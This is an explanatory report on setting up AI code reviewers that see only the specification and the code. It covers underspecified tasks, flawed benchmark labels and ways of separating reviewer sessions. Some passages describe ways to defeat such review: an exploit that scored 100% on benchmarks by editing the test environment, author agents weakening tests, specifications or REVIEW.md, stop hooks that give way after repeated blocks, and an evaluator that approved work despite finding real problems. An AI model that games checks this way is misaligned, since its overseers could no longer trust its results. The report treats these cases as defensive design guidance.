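| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Review by a fresh instance of the same model helped GPT-5.5 solve 15 more problems but made no overall difference for Claude. Claude was a better reviewer of GPT-5.5's programs than a fresh GPT-5.5 was. GPT-5.5 was a worse reviewer of Claude's programs than a fresh Claude was, and it broke four times as many of them as it fixed.

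Claude was the better reviewer of both models' programs. Its reviews left six more problems solved than GPT-5.5's did when GPT-5.5 had written the programs, and ten more when Claude had. If being a different model from the author were the main advantage, GPT-5.5 should have been the better reviewer of Claude's programs. The table therefore shows no sign that Claude gained from reviewing another model's work, though Claude's own programs contained few errors, which could hide such a gain. Claude was also the stronger author, and Xiang and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the effect of who reviews whom from this difference in ability.

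Some of the fixes required little understanding of the problem. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the scoring program from reading the answer. The instructions may have caused some of the damage, because they made the reviewer return a whole program every time. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's correct method of finding a median with one that failed. A reviewer that only reported faults could not have broken anything directly, and would have had to say what was wrong with the original.

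Neither experiment compared two different models of equal ability, so they don't show how much a second model's different training helps. If the only other model available is clearly weaker than the author, a fresh instance of the author is probably the safer choice to edit the code. The weaker model could still provide extra findings, as long as somebody checks them before changing working code.

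## How far can review go when the task is underspecified?

A task is *underspecified* when its written specification leaves open something that decides whether the work is right. If the specification fits two different intentions, a reviewer who has only the specification and the artifact can't tell which one the requester had, however carefully they read. This applies to both human and model reviewers. Audits from 2026 found serious flaws, many of them cases of underspecification, in roughly a quarter to a third of the tasks in several coding benchmarks.

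### The last day for a return

R1 requires the shop to accept a return requested within 30 days of delivery. Suppose a parcel arrives on 10 March. The earlier examples assumed that the customer has until 9 April, the thirtieth day after delivery. But R1 can also be read as counting the day of delivery as day 1, which would make 8 April the last day.

Suppose 100 shops write R1 in exactly these words, and each receives the same corrected program, which accepts requests up to 9 April. Seventy of the shops meant 9 April and 30 meant 8 April. The reviewer reads the same words and the same code every time, so it has no basis for treating any shop differently. It is right 70 times if it always passes the program and 30 times if it always fails it. If it mixes the two verdicts at random, it can expect a result in between, so it can't expect to be right more than 70% of the time.

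The same reasoning works for any task. Let p be the probability that the artifact is correct, given what the reviewer can see:

p = P(correct | specification, artifact)

Passing the artifact is right with probability p, and failing it is right with probability 1 − p. The best verdict is whichever is more likely to be right, so over many cases:

best possible accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

A perfect reviewer is always right when the specification settles everything, because p is then 0 or 1, but does no better than a coin toss when p is 0.5.

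To see how much this could matter, take the benchmark DeepSWE, which has 113 programming tasks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, classed 29 of them (25.7%) as underspecified. Assume that each of the 29 turns on one point with two equally likely readings, and that the reviewer is perfect otherwise. Its accuracy would be:

0.743 × 1 + 0.257 × 0.5 ≈ 87%

The even odds are an assumption, because Yao and colleagues didn't measure how likely each reading was. If one reading were right 80% of the time, the ceiling would be about 95%.

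When the work is equally likely to be right or wrong on a point the specification leaves open, the reviewer makes about the same number of mistakes by always passing it as by always failing it. About 26 in 100 such tasks have an open point. Passing all 26 produces about 13 false acceptances, and failing all 26 produces about 13 false rejections.

### How common is underspecification?

Studies define the problem differently. Yao and colleagues looked for requirements that a task never states. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), Aggarwal and Hu looked for *overspecified tests*, which require details that the specification leaves open. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI looked for any flaw serious enough to break a task.

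| What the audit counted | Benchmark | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated requirement that most models skip | DeepSWE | 25.7% |
| A test that some reasonable, correct program would fail | SWE-bench Verified | 23% |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 35% |
| Any of four serious flaws, according to AI agents and a researcher | SWE-bench Pro | 27.4% |
| Any of four serious flaws, according to software engineers | SWE-bench Pro | 34.1% |

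Yao and colleagues had a model write extra tests for each task and kept only those that the benchmark's reference solution passed. They then ran these tests on programs that had already passed the official ones. They counted a requirement as ambiguous if the task didn't state it and most of the models didn't implement it.

One DeepSWE task requires a flag that reports whether a log window is following its newest entries, but doesn't specify what the flag should report when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution reports false in that case. All 30 programs the researchers examined reported true, because the window was at the end of the log. Another task involves a tool that declares a service recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row. When that number is two, the reference solution resets its counter before reporting the recovery and shows 0, while all seven programs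 showed 2. Yao and colleagues note that one added sentence and an example would settle each point.

The 25.7% could be too high. Tests rarely reward extra work, so a model may detect an unstated requirement and still skip it. The figure could also be too low, because a gap counts only if somebody writes a test that exposes it.

OpenAI's figures cover more than underspecification. The four flaws it counted are vague prompts, misleading prompts, overly strict tests, and tests that check too little. Tests that check too little were the main issue in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. Without those tasks, the totals are roughly 25% for the engineers and 23% for the agents. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks, out of 731, that an automatic filter had flagged, so the totals leave out any flaws the filter missed.

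### Tests that demand more than the task says

Aggarwal and Hu ask whether every correct fix would pass the tests if competent developers wrote it from the specification, without seeing the tests or the original fix. In one Django task, a date widget crashes when somebody submits an enormous year. The bug report requires only that the widget stop crashing, but the test requires it to return the exact string "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, would fail the test.

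Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's specification and tests, then scored the task from 1 to 4. A task counted as overspecified if both models gave it at least 3. Among tasks held back to measure accuracy, the pair flagged 100 of the 112 that human audits had found overspecified and 4 of the 94 that earlier evidence indicated were fine. These were mostly clear cases, so the pair may be less accurate on borderline ones.

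The researchers also ran code to check the flags. They took 2,186 failed patches for flagged tasks from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Claude then loosened the tests where the specification left a choice, and 61% of the patches passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so for comparison the researchers also forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged. With those tests loosened, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them on five tasks.

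The 61% is an upper bound on how many of the patches were correct, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks. Claude was both a judge and the editor of the tests, so the two steps aren't independent. But the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests were too strict.

A benchmark designer can avoid this problem by adding the missing details to the task, but can easily add too much. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested how much different hints helped DeepSeek V4 Flash on 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose tests depended on names that weren't in the existing code.

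| What the model received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Task description only | 10.3% |
| Also the required names | 22.1% |
| Also their types, file locations and inputs | 29.4% |
| Also descriptions of how the code should behave | 72.1% |

A model wrote the descriptions used in the last row after seeing the reference solution, and some of them explained how to solve the task, so the strong result in that row may overstate the value of detailed specifications. For a function that chooses a language setting, the full hint included the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. A reviewer using such a specification would partly be checking whether the artifact copies one particular solution.

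The 72.1% may also be unreliable. Elsewhere in the study, the same model received the same kinds of information in a different layout and solved only 27.9%. Each figure comes from a single run per task.

### When the benchmark's labels are wrong

Most experiments on reviewers count a program as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. Suppose 60 of 100 programs pass and 40 fail, but 10 of the 40 are correct and failed only because a test was overspecified. A reviewer that judges every program correctly accepts 70, and the experimenter records 10 false acceptances out of 40, a rate of 25%. Something like this probably happened with some of the Django changes that Shen and colleagues counted as wrong.

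The labels may be worst on the hardest tasks. According to Aggarwal and Hu, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later because it had found flaws in Pro. Strong reviewers differ mainly on hard tasks, so an experimenter comparing them relies on some of the least trustworthy labels.

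Incorrect programs can also be labeled correct. Yao and colleagues found that, across five benchmarks, 34.4% of the 4,487 programs that passed the official tests violated a requirement of their task. If a reviewer rejected one of these programs, that would be counted as a false rejection.

The reference solution also contains arbitrary choices, so comparing a program with it doesn't establish whether the program is correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, warn that this comparison can reject valid alternatives. Yao and colleagues describe an earlier project, PatchDiff, that looked for patches that behaved differently from the reference. Reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as wrong, and couldn't decide about most of them.

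Wu and colleagues recommend keeping an "uncertain" label for such cases. Labeling every program "right" or "wrong" makes the results look more precise than they are. With the third label, an experimenter could measure a reviewer's accuracy on the settled cases and report separately how it handled the uncertain ones.

### Can a model guess what was meant?

One objection is that models are often good at working out what people want. A competent programmer usually doesn't need "within 30 days" defined, and a model trained on large amounts of code and conversation may not either.

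Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks labelled fine on earlier evidence. The tests required details such as a particular list order and an exact error message, but nearly all of the top submissions passed because the models had made the same choices as the original developers. Across all the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions still solved 31% on average, compared with 88% of the other tasks. On the 68 tasks with missing names, GPT 5.6 Luna solved 55.9% without any hints, far more than DeepSeek.

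The limit already accounts for good guesses, because p includes them. A reviewer who knows that 95% of shops mean 9 April can pass the program and be right 95% of the time. If every open point had similar odds, the ceiling in the DeepSWE illustration would be nearly 99%. So the limit's practical importance depends on how often the obvious guess is right.

The DeepSWE examples show that a reading of the task can be wrong even when every model agrees on it. All 30 log programs used one reading of the flag, while the reference solution used the other. A team that checked for ambiguity by having several models write the program and comparing the results would have found no disagreement about the flag.

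Some of the correct guesses may also come from memory. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent that passes a flagged task has guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the project's code, or recalled it from training. A reviewer could also recall the official fix, and so score above the ceiling for a reviewer with only the specification and the artifact. Recall wouldn't help it with a shop whose code has never been public.

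Guessing probably works best for matters of common practice, such as which type of error to raise. It is less reliable for arbitrary business decisions. For example, nobody can work out from general knowledge whether a particular shop refunds the original delivery charge when a customer returns half an order.

### Finding gaps before the work starts

A person or model can look for unanswered questions in the specification before anyone writes code. For the shop, a careful reader of R1 to R3 might ask what the last day for returns is, what happens if the courier records no delivery date, and where to record a refusal. Once the shop answers, the author and the reviewer can work from the same text.

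Models are only moderately good at this so far. Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested them on design proposals from five open-source projects, including Kubernetes and Rust. Each agent received a proposal as it stood before anyone had commented on it, along with the project's code and its earlier design discussions. It had to list the proposal's defects:

- an omission, where necessary information is missing
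- an ambiguity, where the text has more than one meaning
- an inconsistency with another part of the proposal or with the existing system
- an incorrect statement, which contradicts other information or earlier documents

The researchers compared each list with the criticisms contributors had raised in the real discussion. An agent could name up to 25% more defects than the discussion contained, and defects with broad support counted double. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 44.4%.

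The answer key combines the comments of everyone in a discussion, and a single maintainer might not have raised half of them either. The study has no human score, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 missed more than half of what a human reviewer would find. An agent also got no credit for a real defect that nobody in the discussion had mentioned. Language models rated the importance of each criticism and decided which of the agents' findings matched it, so the score also depends on their judgement.

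*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether coding agents recover unstated requirements while they work. Its 163 tasks come from real Python and Java projects and have an average of 4.53 unstated requirements each. In one task, a program wrongly removes spaces from the ends of fields when it imports tab-separated files. The fix must not change how the program handles comma-separated files, but the bug report doesn't say this.

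Three agent tools, each run with six models, solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A model then examined each failure and identified the earliest stage at which the agent had gone wrong. Depending on the combination of tool and model, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed mainly because the agent had missed a requirement. People also checked 50 of the failures, and their conclusion matched the model's in 46.

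The agents were best at recovering the general purpose and scope of a change, and worse at details of the code. Codex, for instance, covered only about 42% of the unstated points about code structure and naming, and about the same share of those about the meaning of data. Some of these points may have been impossible to recover, because the researchers derived them partly from the developers' finished fixes. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't show how much asking would have helped.

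A specification-only reviewer has much the same task as these agents, because it also has to notice what the text leaves out. But it has the finished code, which may draw its attention to a choice that nobody specified. For example, the `> 30` in the shop's program is a fairly clear prompt to ask about the last day.

### Settling an open point

Nearby code and conventions often resolve a reasonable ambiguity, so OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project. If the shop's existing program for exchanges accepts requests on the thirtieth day after delivery, its program for returns probably should too. But the reviewer should check who wrote the older code. If the same author wrote both programs last week, the second only repeats the guess made in the first. Aggarwal and Hu's judges couldn't see the projects' code, so they may have flagged some details that an existing convention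 would have settled.

When the code doesn't help, the reviewer should answer "cannot tell". In the DeepSWE illustration, an ideal reviewer would give correct verdicts on 74 of 100 tasks and return the other 26 to a person. This would avoid about 13 mistakes, even though the reviewer would know no more than before. A reviewer that never gave a verdict would also make no mistakes, so experimenters should report both how often the reviewer gives a verdict and how often its verdicts are right.

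The reviewer should ask a question when guessing would cost more, on average, than asking. Suppose a wrong verdict costs the shop €50 and a question to the manager costs €5 of her time. The reviewer should then ask whenever its best verdict has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With the 70 to 30 split between 9 April and 8 April, guessing would cost €15 on average, so the reviewer should ask. If 95% of shops meant 9 April, guessing would cost only €2.50 on average, so the reviewer should pass the program and mention that it assumed 9 April.

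A good question gives a case on which the two readings disagree, such as "A parcel arrives on 10 March and the customer asks to return it on 9 April. Should the shop accept?" The manager can answer this in a few seconds, whereas "Is R1 ambiguous?" leaves her to work out the problem herself. The case can also go into the specification as an example for the next reviewer.

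## How is a specification-only reviewer set up in an agent team?

A team sets up a specification-only reviewer by fixing the specification before work starts, giving a separate session only selected files, and having someone other than the author decide how to act on the verdict. Experiments give some support for using a fresh session and letting the reviewer run the code. The advice on frozen documents, budgets and the power to overrule rests on engineering judgement, because none of the experiments tested these separately.

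The whole arrangement has five steps:

1. A person approves the specification and stores it where the author can't change it.
2. When the author finishes, a script copies the specification and the code into a review package.
3. The script starts a new session that can read only that package.
4. The reviewer records a verdict on each requirement, with evidence.
5. The reviewer can then open material that the package left out, such as the author's tests.

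### Freezing the specification

The specification has to be detailed enough for two sessions to work from it without communicating. Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user first, and recommends a written specification that names the files and interfaces involved, lists what is out of scope, and ends with a check of the whole feature.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose a more formal document, the Verification Contract, which a person approves before any code exists. For the shop's R1, it might contain:

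- Claim: the shop accepts a return requested on 9 April for a parcel delivered on 10 March.
- Claim: changing the order date doesn't change the result.
- Evidence required: tests on the thirtieth and thirty-first days after delivery, with several order dates.
- Open question: what happens if the courier recorded no delivery date?

The manager can read this much more quickly than the code. She should answer the open question before the author starts, or the author will have to guess. The team can then record the approved file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody edits the text.

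The author helped set the standard for its own work in a harness (software that coordinates agents) that Anthropic described in March 2026. A planner agent expanded a short prompt into a product specification. Before each stage, the author proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and a separate evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The specification was deliberately general, so they had to agree on testable criteria, and one stage had 27. But an author that misreads R1 could propose counting from the order date, and an evaluator that accepts the proposal will later pass code that does so.

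In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate model writes the acceptance criteria from the task and basic information about the files as they were before the work began. That model never sees the finished work or the author's account of it, so the author can't narrow the goal.

Independent criteria can still be incomplete. In *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026) describe a system at their company, HireNimbus, in which an author and a separate test writer work from the same contract. The contract for one payment feature didn't cover deposits paid outside the payment system, or discounts. The code passed its tests on the second attempt but still calculated some final payments wrongly.

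### Building the review package

A script should build the package, because an author that picks the files or writes the covering message can steer the reviewer. For the shop, the package might contain:

- the approved specification and its hash
- the returns program and the rest of the project, without the repository's history
- the shop's own definition of an order
- sample orders and instructions for running the program
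- a form with a row for each requirement

It would leave out the conversation, the author's summary, the project notes and, at first, the author's tests.

The package should include the rest of the project because a few changed lines are often not enough to judge a change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. In a human evaluation on open-source projects, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. The researchers added both abilities together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered more.

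### Starting a separate session

The reviewer shouldn't be able to change the work it is judging. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example of a reviewer that can read and search files but has no tool for editing them and can't run code. It is better to give the reviewer a disposable copy in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can write and run tests without affecting the original. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a service that works in a cloud sandbox and reproduces every finding before reporting it.

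The agent that wrote the work must not have had access to that sandbox. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

Every session should open with the same message. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* includes a prompt that presents the change as the work of "another engineer". In the earlier experiments on self-attribution, this kind of wording had much less effect than moving the code to a new conversation.

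### How separation fails

A new session can still receive the author's views, or work from documents that the author has changed:

| Leak | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared notes | The new session loads a project file containing the author's decisions | Stop the reviewer from loading it |
| Repository history | The reviewer reads the author's commit messages | Export the files without their history |
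| Author's summary | The author writes the message that starts the review | Use a fixed message |
| Edited specification | The author changes R1 to match its code | Compare the hash with the approved version |
| Edited tests | The author weakens a test that fails | Run the tests from a protected copy |
| Edited review instructions | The author adds a rule to skip the refund code | Have a person approve every change |

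It is easy to overlook notes that the reviewer shares with the rest of the team. According to Anthropic's documentation, a custom subagent in Claude Code (a helper session that the main session starts) loads the project's instruction file and a snapshot of the repository's status by default. A setting stops it from loading the instruction file.

Review instructions can sit in the repository too. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the guide to a paid review service, describes a file, `REVIEW.md`, that every reviewing agent receives as its highest-priority instructions. Teams can use the file to require extra checks or exclude files from review, so anyone who can edit it can weaken the review.

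Telling a model not to look at something is a weaker safeguard than making it unavailable. In *Veritas*, the software that writes verifiers has no connection to the software that holds the correct answers. In the *Agent-as-a-Verifier* experiments, only the prompts limited which tools each model could use, although a sandbox isolated the models that ran and judged checks. That system approved failing work in two groups of attempts because its checks relied on files the author had left behind.

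### Recording the verdict

The reviewer should mark each requirement "met", "not met" or "cannot tell" and attach evidence another person can check, such as the command it ran and the output. Anthropic recommends asking for such evidence because reading it is faster than repeating the check.

Ordinary software can then work out the overall verdict. This guards against a failure seen in early runs of the March harness, where the evaluator found real problems, decided they weren't important and approved the work anyway. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, models propose the checks, run them and assess the evidence, but only a program applying fixed rules can pass the work. The work fails if there is conclusive evidence that it doesn't meet an essential requirement, and a check that crashes never counts towards a pass.

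A check that can't run shouldn't count as a failure of the code either. Sion and April's software couldn't run tests written in one common style, so it reported them as failures on every program. The author model helped expose this problem by objecting that the software called the tests without their arguments. Their two-phase verifier blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. When Sion and April ran those tests properly, the verifier still blocked a correct program in eight runs, mostly because other tests required behaviour that the specification left open.

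When a test reveals a fault, Sion and April's verifier sends the author an example instead of the test. The shop's author would learn that the program refused a return requested on 5 April for a parcel delivered on 10 March, and that this breaks R1. Without the test code, the author is less able to write a program that satisfies only the test. The verifier doesn't repair faults, because it would then be checking its own work.

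At HireNimbus, an arbiter first decides what kind of failure occurred. The author fixes faults in the code, but a missing or ambiguous requirement has to be fixed in the contract, and problems with the test environment go to whoever maintains it. Without this step, the author could rewrite the program several times when the failure came from a question that only the manager can answer.

Once the first verdict is on record, the reviewer can open the withheld material and add a second verdict. Sion and April tested part of this sequence. Their verifier wrote tests from the specification, froze them, and added more after reading the code. Across five runs with 46 planted faults, the frozen tests alone caught the fault in 27 cases, the added tests alone in seven, and both sets in 186.

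### Who controls the reviewer

Managerial independence is one of the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012. For agents, Sion and April interpret it to mean that the author's software doesn't start, configure or stop the reviewer. They replace financial independence with *incentive independence*, meaning that the reviewer's goal doesn't depend on the author's success. A reviewer rewarded whenever work ships has the same incentive as the author.

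Money still matters. A model can't lose its contract, but a small budget can stop it from checking the refund code.

A Claude Code subagent has little managerial independence because the author's session starts it and receives its findings directly. The author can fix a problem and ask for another review immediately, but can also dismiss a finding before anyone else sees it. Sending every finding to the manager and the author at the same time would prevent that.

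Anthropic's paid service gives people outside the session more control. An administrator chooses the repositories, the timing of reviews, and a monthly spending limit. Once spending reaches the limit, the service posts a notice and skips the review, but the developer can still merge the change. The Shuttle programme similarly saved money by leaving the Lambert routine out of a detailed investigation. A team could reserve part of the budget for its riskiest code, or hold changes to that code until the reviewer can run again.

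The service's findings don't block a merge by themselves, although a team can use them to build its own block. Claude Code also offers a *stop hook*, a script that prevents the agent from finishing while a check fails. But Claude Code lets the agent finish after eight consecutive blocks, and an example script in Anthropic's April guide stops blocking after one. These limits prevent endless loops, but they also mean that a stop hook shouldn't be the last check before code reaches customers.

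*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes making verdicts binding. A controller would enforce each rejection, allow a fixed number of retries, and then report which check the work failed. The judging models would receive the work and the matching part of the specification, but no transcripts. Afoud and Wu have so far tested only part of the design, in 47 runs of a small model answering factual questions, so the results are weak evidence about code review.

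Binding verdicts make false rejections more costly, so a person needs the power to overrule the reviewer. The shop might divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What the requirements say | The manager |
| Which model reviews, and when | A build server with settings the author can't change |
| How much the reviewer can spend | The manager, from a budget separate from the author's |
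| Whether to dispute a finding | The author, with evidence |
| Whether to overrule a finding | A person, who records the reason |

This division is a matter of judgement. The experiments compared reviewers by what they saw, which model they used or how they reached a verdict, but didn't test what happens when the author controls the reviewer's settings or budget.

### What the designs achieved

Sion and April's experiment comes closest to testing the whole arrangement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. Fresh sessions then wrote more tests, and the researchers counted how many planted faults each set detected.

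| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 85.1% | none |
| Fresh session, without the code | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Fresh session, with the code | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Fresh session, first without the code and then with it | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, first without the code and then with it | 85.1% | 70,000 |

The two-phase fresh session's tests caught about 44 of the 46 faults on average, compared with 39 for the author's tests. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006), and Sion and April had preregistered the comparison. But the author didn't get a second chance to write tests in its own session, so some of the gain may come from the extra work.

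All the programs the author wrote were correct, so the experiment shows that a fresh session wrote more thorough tests, but not that it would catch the author's mistakes. Correct code also can't mislead a test writer into expecting the wrong result, which may explain why the session that saw the code did better than the one that didn't. The earlier results on faulty programs were the opposite.

When choosing among five attempts at the same task, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* ranked a successful attempt first in 30 of the 36 groups that contained both successes and failures. A method that had the same model score transcripts did so in 24. The comparison may favour *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts was correct, so a verifier that gave every attempt the same verdict would have scored 36.

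When Sun, Chen and colleagues attached the verifier to a working agent, the agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and did better on two smaller sets of mathematics and security problems. But the verifier could send the agent back to work, which gave the agent more time as well as better information. The researchers ran each task only once with the verifier and once without.

In work on 17 features, the HireNimbus system caught five bugs or gaps before merging. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these the company would have caught anyway.

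OpenAI's reviewer is used much more widely, but often works without a complete specification. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. A change in the code doesn't prove that the comment was right. The author and reviewer also share the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure whether the model learns to evade its own checks.

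Anthropic's engineers seem satisfied with its review service. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which describes months of internal use, says the engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. Some engineers may ignore a bad finding without marking it, so the true error rate could be higher.

### When the cost is worth it

Anthropic's March harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent when both built a game maker from the same prompt. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the harness produced one that mostly worked. The harness also planned a much larger product, so the extra cost wasn't all for review. A later version took about four hours and $124 to build a music program.

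Reviewing only the finished change is cheaper than reviewing several versions of it. Anthropic's service costs $15 to $25 per review on average, so a company with 40 changes a month would pay $600 to $1,000 to review each change once, or five times that to review five versions of each. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* made the working agent take roughly ten times as long.

The evaluator in the March harness also took several rounds of tuning. Its designer read the logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote the instructions. Even then, it missed bugs in parts of the program that it hadn't explored thoroughly. When a stronger model took over writing the code, the evaluator became unnecessary for many tasks but still helped with the hardest ones. This is one engineer's experience, but it suggests that a team should reconsider its reviewer whenever it changes models.

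Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer could recover a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. However, as the token budget shrank, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test used problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found, which may be easier for a similar reviewer to find again.

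Following up every finding has a cost as well. Anthropic warns that it leads to unnecessary layers of code and tests for cases that can't happen. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a finding is worth reporting:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a finding has a 44% chance of being correct, checking it costs the shop €5, and a false alarm wastes another €10. If a real fault would cost €50, the finding is worth reporting:

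0.44 × 50 − 5 − 0.56 × 10 = €11.40

If the fault would cost only €10, reporting it loses €6.20 on average. The reviewer should report a €10 fault only if it is at least 75% sure.
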